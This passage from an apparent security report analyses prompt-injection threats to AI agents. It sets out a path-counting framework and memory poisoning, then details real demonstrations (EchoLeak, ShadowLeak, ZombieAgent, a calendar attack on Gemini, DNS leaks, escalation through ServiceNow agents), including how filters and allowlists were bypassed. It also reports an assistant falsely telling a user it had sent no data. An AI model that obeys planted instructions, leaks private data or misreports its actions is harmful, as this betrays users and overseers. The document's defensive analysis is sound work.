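An entry point is a service through which an outsider's text reaches the agent's context. A private source is a service from which the agent can read data that the attacker is not allowed to see. An exit channel is any action whose effect an outsider can observe.

Data exfiltration requires an entry point, a private source and an exit channel. This is the lethal trifecta, restated in terms of services.

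Privilege escalation requires an entry point and a right that the agent holds and the attacker lacks. It doesn't require private data or an exit channel. For example, an attacker who wants the agent to delete a code branch doesn't need the agent to send anything back.

Persistent state corruption requires an entry point and a store that the agent will read again later. Usually the agent must also be able to write to the store. Sometimes the attacker can write to it directly, for instance by adding a document to a public site that the agent indexes, in which case the store is also the entry point.

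The table lists the permissions that can make each goal possible for an attacker. Only exfiltration needs a combination of roles, which the table gives in brackets. For the other two goals, the attacker needs the listed permission and any entry point.

| Service | Data exfiltration | Privilege escalation | Persistent state corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read mail (entry point and private source); send mail (exit channel) | Write in the employee's name | Create filters or forwarding rules |
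| Calendar | Read events (entry point and private source); invite outsiders (exit channel) | Move or cancel meetings | Edit recurring events that the agent consults |
| File drive | Read files (private source); share them outside (exit channel) | Edit or delete files | Edit documents that the agent consults |
| Code repository | Read public issues (entry point); read private code (private source); publish (exit channel) | Change or merge code | Edit the agent's instruction files |
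| Browser | Open outside pages (entry point); request addresses or submit forms (exit channel) | Act on sites where the employee has logged in | Change saved settings on those sites |
| Shell | Download files (entry point); read local files (private source); upload files (exit channel) | Run commands with the employee's rights | Write configuration or start-up files |
| Payments | Read transactions and their reference lines (entry point and private source); pay with a reference line (exit channel) | Make a payment | Save a new payee |
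| Cloud account | Read stored data and keys (private source); make storage public (exit channel) | Create machines or grant access | Change settings that later sessions load |
| Memory | Read notes (private source) | None outside the memory itself | Save or edit notes |
| Other agents | Receive messages (entry point); request data (private source); pass messages on (exit channel) | Delegate work to an agent with more rights | Write to a shared memory |

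Real products divide these permissions differently. For example, a file drive becomes an entry point for attackers once outsiders can add files to it, and a browser becomes a source of private data if it opens with the employee's accounts logged in.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for the three exfiltration roles in 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. They ran the tools and confirmed at least one role in 1,062 of them, or 8.7 percent. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data, 190 could send data out, and only two could do all three.

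Each role is most common in a different type of service. Social media servers were the most likely to bring in outside text (28 percent of them did), development and testing servers to read private data (29 percent), and mail and messaging servers to send data out (37 percent). These shares are probably too low, because about 30 percent of all the servers needed accounts that the researchers had trouble getting. They also confirmed only 5.6 percent of mail and messaging servers as entry points, although most mailboxes accept messages from strangers.

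A company that approves tools one at a time can easily miss the danger of combining them, because most tools have a single role. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a tool that reads files and another that makes web requests. Each may comply with the company's security policy, but together they let an attacker steal the files. A database tool and a mail tool can expose customer records in the same way.

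### Counting the office assistant's paths

The number of exfiltration paths is the number of entry points times the number of private sources times the number of exit channels. In the invented example of the office assistant, suppose outsiders cannot write to the drive or the repository, the assistant cannot share anything from either directly with outsiders, and its browser has no logged-in accounts. The example leaves out the assistant's memory for now.

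The assistant then has three entry points (mail, calendar and web), four private sources (mail, calendar, drive and repository) and three exit channels (mail, calendar and web). That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 paths for exfiltrating data. On one of them, an attacker places instructions on a web page telling the assistant to open a contract on the drive and copy its text into a calendar invitation to an outside address.

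Removing the browser leaves 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 paths, because the browser was both an entry point and an exit channel. If the company keeps the browser but lets the assistant send mail and attachments only to colleagues, 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths remain. Accepting mail only from colleagues while leaving outgoing mail open would also leave 2 × 4 × 3 = 24.

Restricting incoming mail does more to prevent privilege escalation, however, than restricting outgoing mail. Suppose the assistant has three rights that an outsider lacks: it can write in the employee's name, change the calendar and change the code. With three entry points, an attacker has 3 × 3 = 9 ways to attempt privilege escalation. Restricting outgoing mail leaves all nine, because the attacker can still have the assistant deceive a colleague. Restricting incoming mail removes one entry point and leaves six. A company that worries only about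 leaks might consider the two measures equivalent and choose the weaker one.

The company can reduce the number of exfiltration paths to zero only by removing every entry point, every private source or every exit channel, which eliminates one of the three conditions of the lethal trifecta. The count will be too low if the inventory of these is incomplete. For example, if the window that displays the assistant's replies loads images from the web, there is a fourth exit channel and the original 36 paths become 48.

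### Paths that run through memory

Memory lets an attacker meet the three conditions in different sessions. Suppose the company follows both rules by splitting the assistant's work into two kinds of session. In research sessions, the assistant can browse the web but has no private source. In office sessions, it can read the drive and the repository and send mail to anyone, but it receives no outside text. Neither kind of session contains a complete path, since the counts are 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 for research and 0 × 2 × 1 = 0 for office work.

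Now suppose both kinds of session share a memory whose notes contain nothing secret. Text on a web page causes the assistant to save a note that contracts must always also go to a certain archive address, which the attacker controls. Three weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the lawyer. The office session loads the note, and the assistant sends a second copy to the attacker. The two sessions together have one entry point, two private sources and one exit channel, which gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 paths.

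Meta assumes in the Rule of Two that a new session starts with a fresh context, but here part of the context is three weeks old. This design therefore complies only on a casual reading of the rule, because research sessions have A and C while office sessions have B and C. Developers can fix the rule by treating saved notes as untrustworthy input when a later session loads them. They could also treat memory as a sensitive system, in which case the research session has all three properties as soon as it can write a note.

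Private data stored in an agent's memory can also leak in a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test case in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day. On the fourth day, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and writes it into the report. A check limited to the second session could miss the leak because the agent would appear to be using its own notes.

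The opportunity also grows with time. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) models it with a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that one interaction with outside content leaves untrusted text in a store from which the agent may later retrieve it. After *N* interactions, the chance that this has happened at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of a thousand interactions leaves untrusted text retrievable is about 63 percent. An assistant that reads 50 outside items a day would reach a thousand interactions in 20 working days. This estimate assumes that the interactions are independent and that nobody detects or deletes the text. The chance of a successful attack is lower, because most of the untrusted text that stays retrievable will be harmless.

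### Exposure and likelihood

The number of connected services is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because a single service can be enough for exfiltration if it lets the agent read an attacker's text, access private data and send that data out. For example, an agent with access only to an employee's mailbox can read an attacker's message, open older mail and send it to the attacker. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a server for Microsoft 365 and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Willison gives another example, GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues and private code and publish the result.

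The number of paths is a better guide to exposure, but it does not measure an attack's chance of success. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools each, and attacks succeeded in 0 to 8 of 10 attempts per chain. The chain that always failed combined a web scraper, a project board and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The researchers think the model was hard to manipulate because the tools had so little to do with one another. Chains of related tools tended to succeed more often.

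The choice of model mattered even more. Zhao and colleagues tested one path, from a web page to a local file and then to an email, on several models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 leaked the file in 45 of 60. In these tests, an agent with 36 paths and a resistant model would probably have been safer than an agent with one path and DeepSeek R1. The researchers used only three wordings, though, so the models that resisted every attempt might still leak the file with a different wording.

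Multiplying the 36 paths by an average success rate does not give a valid forecast, because the same model makes the decisions on all of them, and an instruction that fails on one path will often fail on the others. The count is most useful for comparing two designs of the same agent or for finding the permission whose removal closes the most paths.

Data also travels along such paths when nobody is attacking. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models on 147 controlled tasks that involved several MCP servers. The agents moved passwords and keys from one service to another while carrying out their tasks as instructed, because the tasks had them read from one service and write to another. A company therefore has reason to close some of these paths even if it considers prompt injection unlikely.

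### Privilege-escalation distance

The path count is the number of routes, whereas the privilege-escalation distance that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose is the length of the shortest one, which is three steps for the office assistant. Removing the browser cuts the exfiltration paths from 36 to 16 but leaves the distance at three, because the route through mail is just as short. A company that looked only at the distance would see no improvement. The distance is more informative when calculated separately for each privileged action, because a single minimum gives no information about the other actions.

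In the split design, a web page has to pass through a research session's context and a tool call into memory, and then through an office session's context and another tool call before the assistant sends the mail. That path has six steps. But if writing to memory also counts as a privileged action, the minimum for the whole system is still three steps, from the web page to memory.

An attack with six steps is not necessarily harder to carry out than one with three. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe attacks in which one tool sets up the use of another, and these are harder to detect because each step looks harmless by itself. Memory may even make the second half of the attack easier, because the assistant then reads the instruction as one of its own notes rather than as text from an outside source.

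### Attacks that these conditions miss

Some attacks falsify the content of something the user has requested, so they need no forbidden data flow or extra action. One defence fixes the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text and has a separate model without tools do the reading. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that hostile text then cannot add a tool call but can still change a value the plan uses. In its example, an injection makes the reading model quote the user's notes in a reply, which the agent then sends as planned.

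Finer labels help with part of this problem. Costa and colleagues let a rule treat each part of a tool call separately, so it can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted context while allowing the text to depend on a web search. A company could likewise require the account number for a payment to come from its own list of suppliers rather than from the invoice, but it has no such list for the contents of a summary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that controls on actions do not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary.

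The same paper raises a harder case, in which the user wants untrusted text to cause an action. An employee might ask the assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. If the assistant reads the message itself, a strict trusted-action rule blocks the action the employee asked for. Current systems handle this by asking the user. According to the paper, the deepest open problem in the area is the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be secured.

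Asking the user to approve data can take less effort than asking them to approve every action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the system relabels it as trusted, and the agent can carry out all ten tasks after one question instead of ten. But the endorsement also covers any line the user overlooked. Chang and colleagues add that such a review works only if the user can see everything the agent receives.

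Insiders are another difficulty. In an example by Chang and colleagues, two people send the agent the same malicious instruction, one from outside the company and one from inside. The system trusts only inside mail, so it restricts only the outsider's instruction. The office assistant would have the same problem if it accepted mail only from colleagues. A dishonest colleague, or someone who had taken over a colleague's account, could still use the assistant to open files the colleague has no right to see.

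People can also mislabel a source by mistake. Suppose the company marks a folder on the drive as trusted because only employees can add files to it, and then an employee uploads a supplier's PDF. The folder is now an entry point, but neither the path count nor the trusted-action rule covers it. Kolluri and colleagues' guarantee depends on appropriate labels and correct policies. They also assume that the tools are trustworthy, so their guarantee doesn't cover a malicious tool that the user has installed.

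*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that stored text can lose its label when models paraphrase and combine what they read. Treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted would be safer, but it could block much of the agent's useful work. Current defences also tend to check a memory entry only when the agent writes it.

This can also happen within one long session. Coding agents condense a long history into a summary to save space. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) found that the summary format has no field for a statement's source, so a note taken from a project's README looks the same as one the user gave. In either case, as Surapani and colleagues describe for poisoned memory, the agent later acts on a decision about authority that no person made.

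*PerMIT* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for memory. Untrusted text becomes trusted only if the system displays it to the user and the user confirms it. The system then saves a new, trusted copy and leaves the original marked as untrusted. In the example of the false archive address, the employee would see the note before any office session could use it, though he would still have to realise that the company has no such archive.

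## Demonstrations on real products: data exfiltration

Since early 2025, security researchers have shown that an outsider could extract private data from several widely used assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Each attack used an entry point, a source of private data and a channel for sending it out. The entry points and sources were mostly familiar, such as email, calendars and files. The exit channels varied more, and most of the vendors' known fixes targeted them.

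### Web requests

Four of the attacks sent private text out inside a web address, which the attacker could then read in his server's log. The one known as EchoLeak used the address of an image. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email its employees. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an email that made Copilot pick the most sensitive information in its context and put it into an image address. His team at Aim Labs, a security research group, had to get past four safeguards:

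- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an assistant, and the classifier let it through.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links and images written in a less common notation.
- The browser loaded images only from a list of approved domains. One approved address, which belonged to Microsoft Teams, would fetch any other address on request. The browser therefore contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.
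- Copilot could have named the email as a source. A line in the email asked the recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

Copilot also had to retrieve the email. It looks for text related to the employee's question, so it would rarely retrieve an email on a single subject. The researchers therefore wrote one long email with many sections, each introduced as a guide to a different office topic. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved this email for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

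EchoLeak became known as a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though he does have to ask Copilot a question that brings the email up. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send mail by itself. The data left through the window that displayed Copilot's answers, so a list of its tools would not have revealed the route.

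Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that started with a link. Copilot's web address can include a question, which Copilot answers as soon as the page opens. The attacker sends the victim a link to Microsoft's genuine site that contains a question the attacker wrote. Copilot receives this text as if the user had typed it, so a defence based on trusting the user's words more than outside text would not help.

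The attacker could obtain any information Copilot had about the user, including their location and past conversations, by having Copilot include it in requests for web pages. Microsoft's safeguard removed private data from only the first request. When Varonis had Copilot twice fetch an address containing a secret phrase, the safeguard removed the phrase the first time but not the second. The attacker's server could also answer each request with a further instruction, so nobody could tell from the original link what data Copilot would eventually send. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab.

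Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) combined this kind of entry with an exit much like EchoLeak's. A link opened Copilot's search page for businesses and made Copilot search the victim's mail, calendar and files. Microsoft's software made images harmless by turning them into plain text, but only after the answer was finished. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the software acted. The approved domain this time was Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search fetches any image address a visitor supplies. Ravia had published a list of approved domains that included Bing a year earlier.

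In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the first request left from the user's browser, where an employer's security software might have seen it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that sent data from OpenAI's servers instead. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers material for reports. In the test, a user had connected a Gmail account and asked for research on the day's mail about a new employee. The inbox held a genuine message with the employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker with instructions to send those details to a website. Deep Research opened the attacker's URL with the details in it and showed the user nothing about this.

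The attack took several rounds to develop. Deep Research refused a direct request, then disguised versions of it. Later versions sometimes got it to open the address, but often without the data. In the version that worked, the model encoded the data first, so the part of the system that made the web request received only an unreadable string. Radware reports that this version succeeded 100 percent of the time in repeated tests.

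### One address per character

OpenAI then prohibited ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it opened. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware's researchers got around this rule. The attacker's email supplied a fixed address for each letter and digit, and one for the space. ChatGPT opened the addresses that spelled out the private data, and the attacker read the data from the order of the requests in his log.

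To preserve the order of the characters, the researchers also made a numbered set of addresses for each position. Each position needs 26 addresses for letters and 10 for digits, so a block of *b* characters needs 36*b* addresses, or 360 for a block of ten.

The ban on altering addresses could not have prevented exfiltration, because it did not limit how many addresses the agent could choose from. If an agent can choose among *k* addresses that the attacker observes, each request carries up to log₂ *k* bits of information. With 37 addresses, that is about 5.2 bits, enough for one letter, digit or space. The ban did make the theft slower and more conspicuous in the logs.

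The basic attack began with the email and required the user only to ask ChatGPT for help with Gmail. The attacker could take data from the mailbox, from other connected services such as Google Drive or GitHub, or from ChatGPT's memory and chat history.

Radware then made the theft continue across conversations. To prevent this, OpenAI had barred chats that used connected services from also using memory, and had stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses if they came from memory. The researchers found that the first rule blocked memory only after a chat had used connected services, so ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use the services afterwards.

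They prepared a file that caused ChatGPT to save two instructions in memory when the user shared it. One was to read a particular email from the attacker and carry out the task in it before answering any message. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The addresses were in the email, not in the memory, which is presumably why the second rule did not stop the attack. The user had to share the file only once, and from then on ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before each answer, even in new chats.

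The same access to memory also allowed attacks that caused harm without sending data out. The researchers changed a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave misleading medical advice. They also designed a way for the attack to spread, in which ChatGPT leaked addresses from the victim's inbox and the attacker's server automatically sent the malicious email to each address.

### Publishing the data on a shared service

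An agent can also leak data by writing it where the attacker can read it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, connected to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub hosts software projects, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. The researchers set up a test account with several private projects and a public one, a small Pacman game. They then filed an issue containing the attacker's instructions on the public project.

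The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the malicious one, opened the private projects and put what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to the game. Anyone can see pull requests on a public project, so this one revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who read each request would have had a good chance of noticing that Claude was about to open private projects to review public bug reports.

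### One calendar as entry, source and exit

The attack on Google's Gemini needed only a single service. Miggo Security, the company that found it, hid the instructions in a calendar invitation. The Hacker News and Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quote the company's report, from which the sequence is clear:

1. The attacker creates an event and invites the target. The event's description contains the instructions, which have no effect while the event sits in the calendar.
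2. The target asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini reads the calendar to answer it, and the attacker's instructions enter its context together with the target's private meetings.
3. Gemini summarises the private meetings of a given day, creates a new event and writes the summary into its description.
4. Gemini tells the target that the time slot is free.
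5. The attacker opens the new event and reads the summary.

The calendar is the entry point in the first two steps, the private source in the second and third, and the exit channel in the last. The notation used for the office assistant gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 path. The exit is easy to overlook because adding an event seems like a change to the user's own calendar rather than a message to anyone.

The attacker could read the new event only if the company's calendar settings allowed it, which Miggo found was the case "in many enterprise calendar configurations". Otherwise, Gemini would still have followed the attacker's instructions and added the event, but no data would have reached the attacker. Miggo describes the theft as happening without any action by the target, though the target does have to ask Gemini about the calendar.

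The private source is the hardest of the three roles to remove, since a calendar assistant has to read meetings. A company could remove the entry point by keeping the descriptions in outside invitations away from Gemini, but then Gemini couldn't read the agendas and dial-in details in them. Gemini could close the exit by making every event it creates private, or by asking the user before creating one that others can see.

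The permitted-flow rule described by Kolluri and colleagues would also block the third step, because the attacker is allowed to read the new event but not the meetings summarised in it. But to apply the rule, the software has to determine who will be able to see an event before the event is created. That depends on the calendar's sharing settings, which an administrator may have chosen years earlier for unrelated reasons.

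### Lookups and shared infrastructure

ChatGPT can write and run Python code in an isolated environment, or container, that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that data could still leave through DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The container could look up names, and a lookup passes from server to server until it reaches one responsible for the name. If the attacker controls that server, they can receive data encoded in the name even though the container never connects to their site.

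The attack started from either a prompt that the user pasted into the chat, perhaps from a web page of productivity tips, or a customised version of ChatGPT that the attacker had published. The researchers built a customised version that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it answered that it had not.

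According to Check Point Research, the model gave that answer because it operated on the assumption that the container could not send anything out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer of data. OpenAI's usual approval dialog did not appear. The researchers also used the channel in the other direction, to send commands to the container and run them there.

In September 2026, the same company disclosed a channel between different customers' accounts. When ChatGPT's containers needed software packages, they fetched them from a store inside OpenAI's network. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach notes to a package in the store, and containers belonging to other accounts could read them. Two containers that could not contact each other directly could therefore exchange messages through these notes, splitting long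 messages into pieces.

The attacker first had to use a prompt or a shared conversation to get an instruction into the victim's session telling ChatGPT to check the store. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, but also read the attacker's command from the store, carried it out and left the result there. In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved mail from the victim's connected Gmail account. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* notes that the attacker could obtain only what the victim's session was allowed to access, so a user with no connected services risked much less.

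Such cases make it hard to list every way data can leave. An administrator could have found the mail, calendar and GitHub channels by reading the tool descriptions, but the lookups and the package store belonged to OpenAI's infrastructure, which customers can't inspect.

### What the repairs changed

The table shows the user's role in each attack and the dates of the fix. A dash means the accounts cited here give no date for the report to the maker. The dates for Reprompt come from BeyondMachines.

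| Attack | What the user had to do | Reported to the maker | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Ask a question that brought up the email | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| GitHub MCP (Claude Desktop) | Ask about open issues and allow the tool calls | – | No repair to the server |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT Deep Research) | Request research on the mailbox | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 |
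| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | Click a link | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | Ask for help with mail; for the memory stage, share a file once | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Calendar (Gemini) | Ask about the schedule | – | By January 2026 |
| DNS lookups (ChatGPT) | Paste a prompt or open a customised ChatGPT | – | 20 February 2026 |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot search) | Click a link | – | By 15 June 2026 |
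| Package store (ChatGPT) | Admit the first instruction, then send any message | – | By September 2026 |

Where both dates are known, the repair took between about seven weeks and four and a half months. The makers fixed most of these problems on their own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Check Point Research says OpenAI had identified the problem behind the DNS channel before receiving the report.

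Most of the fixes whose details are known closed or narrowed one route for getting data out. OpenAI ended that attack by shutting down the package store that the researchers had used, though Check Point warns that other companies' systems may have a similar design. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI banned ChatGPT from altering web addresses, but attackers could still use fixed ones. After ZombieAgent, it added a much stronger restriction. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT may now open a link from an email only if the link is publicly well known, which blocks addresses that an attacker has just created for the purpose.

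Attackers can get around a list of approved sites if one of those sites passes on data or lets outsiders read it. EchoLeak and SearchLeak each relied on an approved Microsoft service that fetched other addresses. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a simpler case. OpenAI's list of safe sites included windows.net, where Microsoft's cloud customers can open storage accounts and inspect their access logs. An attacker could rent storage there and read the stolen data in the log. Approving a domain therefore means trusting everyone who can rent part of it and every function on it that fetches outside pages.

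A vendor can also block one route for leaking data and leave another open in the same product. Google had measures against leaks through images in Gemini's answers, but Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* found that they did not apply when Gemini opened a web page itself. Google has since closed that route.

Fewer measures removed one of the three conditions. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches for EchoLeak reportedly let companies restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in certain contexts. Where a company applies this restriction, attackers can't use outside email to reach Copilot, even if there are still ways to send data out. However, Copilot may then miss a customer's email when an employee asks about that customer.

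For the GitHub attack, Invariant Labs proposed letting an agent work with only one project per session. An agent that has read issues on the public game can't open the private projects, so it has no private GitHub data to leak. The rule doesn't depend on recognising a malicious issue or anticipating every way of publishing text. But it prevents ordinary work that spans two projects, and it covers only GitHub, so an agent with access to local files could still leak those.

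Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the tools worked as intended. Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, a developer's account of the case, found no official response from GitHub and no CVE number, the identifier for publicly listed flaws. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both have CVE numbers. A company that tracks risks only through the CVE catalogue would miss the GitHub case, even though users are left to fix it themselves.

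OpenAI also tried to keep conditions apart by separating memory from connected services. This failed because it covered only one order of events. A rule against using both, in either order, would have blocked the memory stage of ZombieAgent, but it would also have prevented ChatGPT from using what it remembered about a user while helping with that user's mail.

Makers face a trade-off between the two kinds of repair. People connect an assistant to their mail so that it can read strangers' messages alongside private ones. The exit is therefore the only condition a maker can restrict without removing the feature. Closing exits one by one makes attacks harder. ZombieAgent needed dozens of addresses, while ShadowLeak had needed one, and SearchLeak needed a click, whereas EchoLeak had not. But in both pairs, researchers found a new exit within about a year of the earlier repair.

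### How much a demonstration proves

A single success proves that a path existed. Most of those who found the flaws sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to make flaws sound alarming, but several cases have independent confirmation. Microsoft issued CVE numbers for EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and Google confirmed the calendar flaw. Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced ZombieAgent. The maker has not confirmed the GitHub case, but Invariant Labs published the full record of the agent's actions.

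The success rates are much less certain. Radware reports a 100 percent success rate for ShadowLeak but doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were ten, the true rate could be as low as 74 percent at 95 percent confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The figure also applies only to an email that the researchers had refined against this agent, and to a user request that suited that email.

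An attacker who emails strangers faces additional obstacles. His chance of success with one target is a product of four probabilities:

P(delivered) × P(read by the agent | delivered) × P(obeyed | read) × P(data arrives | obeyed).

Each bar means "given that". The researchers guaranteed the first two steps by placing the email in the inbox and asking a question that led the agent to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the emails get past the spam filter and one recipient in five asks a suitable question. Even if the agent then always obeys and the data always arrives, the attack succeeds against only 10 percent of targets. That would still be serious if the attacker can send thousands of emails.

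Demonstrations also don't show that anyone was harmed. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. That description fits what the attack could do, but their own timeline records no exploitation outside the research, and Microsoft publicly said the same, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

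This kind of ambiguity can lead to errors in AI incident databases. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, states that thefts had already occurred before OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. However, the entry's summary is AI-generated, and Radware reports only its own tests. Anyone who uses such entries to estimate how often attackers steal data would count this demonstration as an actual theft.

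The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, though. ZombieAgent still worked when Radware reported it, and OpenAI took another 81 days to fix it. If data leaked from OpenAI's servers, the victim's employer would find no trace of it in its own network logs, so only OpenAI could look for earlier thefts. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than an employer's would be, because Microsoft runs the servers the data would have passed through.

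Published cases are also a selected sample, because researchers choose popular products, keep trying until something works and seldom publish their failures. Nine successes therefore can't show what share of products is vulnerable, or whether that share is falling. The models have also changed. Ravia names GPT-4 as the model behind Copilot at the time of EchoLeak, and a newer model might refuse the same email. However, a better model would not have changed the list of approved domains, and the Bing entry on that list could still be used to send data out in 2026.

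## Demonstrations on real products: privilege escalation

Researchers have demonstrated four forms of privilege escalation through AI agents and the systems that run them. The forms differ in where the attacker's extra rights come from. In the first, an outsider's text makes an agent run commands on its user's computer. In the second, one agent passes a task to another that has wider rights. In the third, an attacker takes over the account under which an agent runs. In the fourth, another program sends the agent commands, which the agent accepts as if they came from its user.

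### From text to code execution

Code execution means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine, usually with all the rights of the logged-in user. Early cases involved the frameworks that developers use to build applications on language models. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports 19 code-execution flaws in 11 of these frameworks. Typically, the framework ran code the model had written without isolating it, so anyone who could influence the model's output could run code on the server.

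Coding agents are supposed to run commands, and their main protection is to ask the user first. CVE-2025-53773, a Copilot flaw that Maloyan and Namiot list under both escalation and persistence, let attackers bypass this protection and run commands as the developer. They only needed to be able to write text that Copilot would read. The approval step worked, but Copilot could change the setting that determined whether approval was necessary, and no component checked who had asked for that change.

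According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record of the flaw, the attacker needed no prior rights, but the user had to take some action. CISA added an assessment on 13 August 2025, a day after publication, that rated the technical impact as total and listed no known exploitation. GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until 17.14.12.

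The official description, reproduced in stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), classifies the flaw as command injection, in which a program fails to neutralise special elements in outside input. The category fits awkwardly because a planted instruction can be ordinary English, with no special characters for the program to remove.

Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, later tested how outside text could mislead Copilot's chat extension. The Stack reports that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant of the models he tried, but that he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users must keep watching what the model does.

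A flaw in Cursor, another coding tool, showed in January 2026 that watching an agent's commands may not be enough to prevent an attack. The Hacker News reports that Cursor trusted certain commands built into the command line and ran them without asking. An attacker could use planted text to make Cursor run these commands and change the environment in which later commands ran. A harmless-looking command that the user approved would then execute the attacker's code, even if the user had read the command correctly.

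### Through other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task that one can't complete alone. In 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that secures business software, used this feature to read a ticket his account had no permission to open.

Costello deployed several agents in a chat channel open only to an administrator. One of ServiceNow's ready-made agents read and categorised tickets, and another could read, create and change records. He then logged in as an ordinary user who could create tickets but not read other people's. He created a ticket and planted an instruction in its description to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one, with help from other agents if necessary.

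When the administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, that agent got the second one to copy the confidential text into the ordinary user's own ticket, where he could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The copy did not break the access rules. Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of the person who started the conversation, so the software checked whether the administrator could read one ticket and edit the other, and she could. It did not check whether the request came from her or from the ticket. The permitted-flow rule described by Kolluri and colleagues would have stopped the copy, because the ticket's author was not allowed to read the confidential text.

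In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role. This is escalation even in MITRE's narrow sense, because the account gained new permissions that the attacker could use without the agent. Where the company had set up outgoing mail, he could also email records outside the company.

The agents in these tests found each other because of three defaults. The available language models supported discovery, the software put all agents in the same channel into one team, and it marked each newly published agent as discoverable. An administrator who added an agent with wide rights therefore extended what every other agent in the channel could get done, often without realising it. Unlike in what Microsoft calls inter-agent trust escalation, no agent in these tests lied about its identity.

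### Through credentials and service identities

Programs in the cloud usually run under a service account, an identity meant for software. A program on a cloud machine can request a temporary token that proves this identity from the metadata service, which is available at an internal address. Anyone who gets the token can use the account's rights until the token expires.

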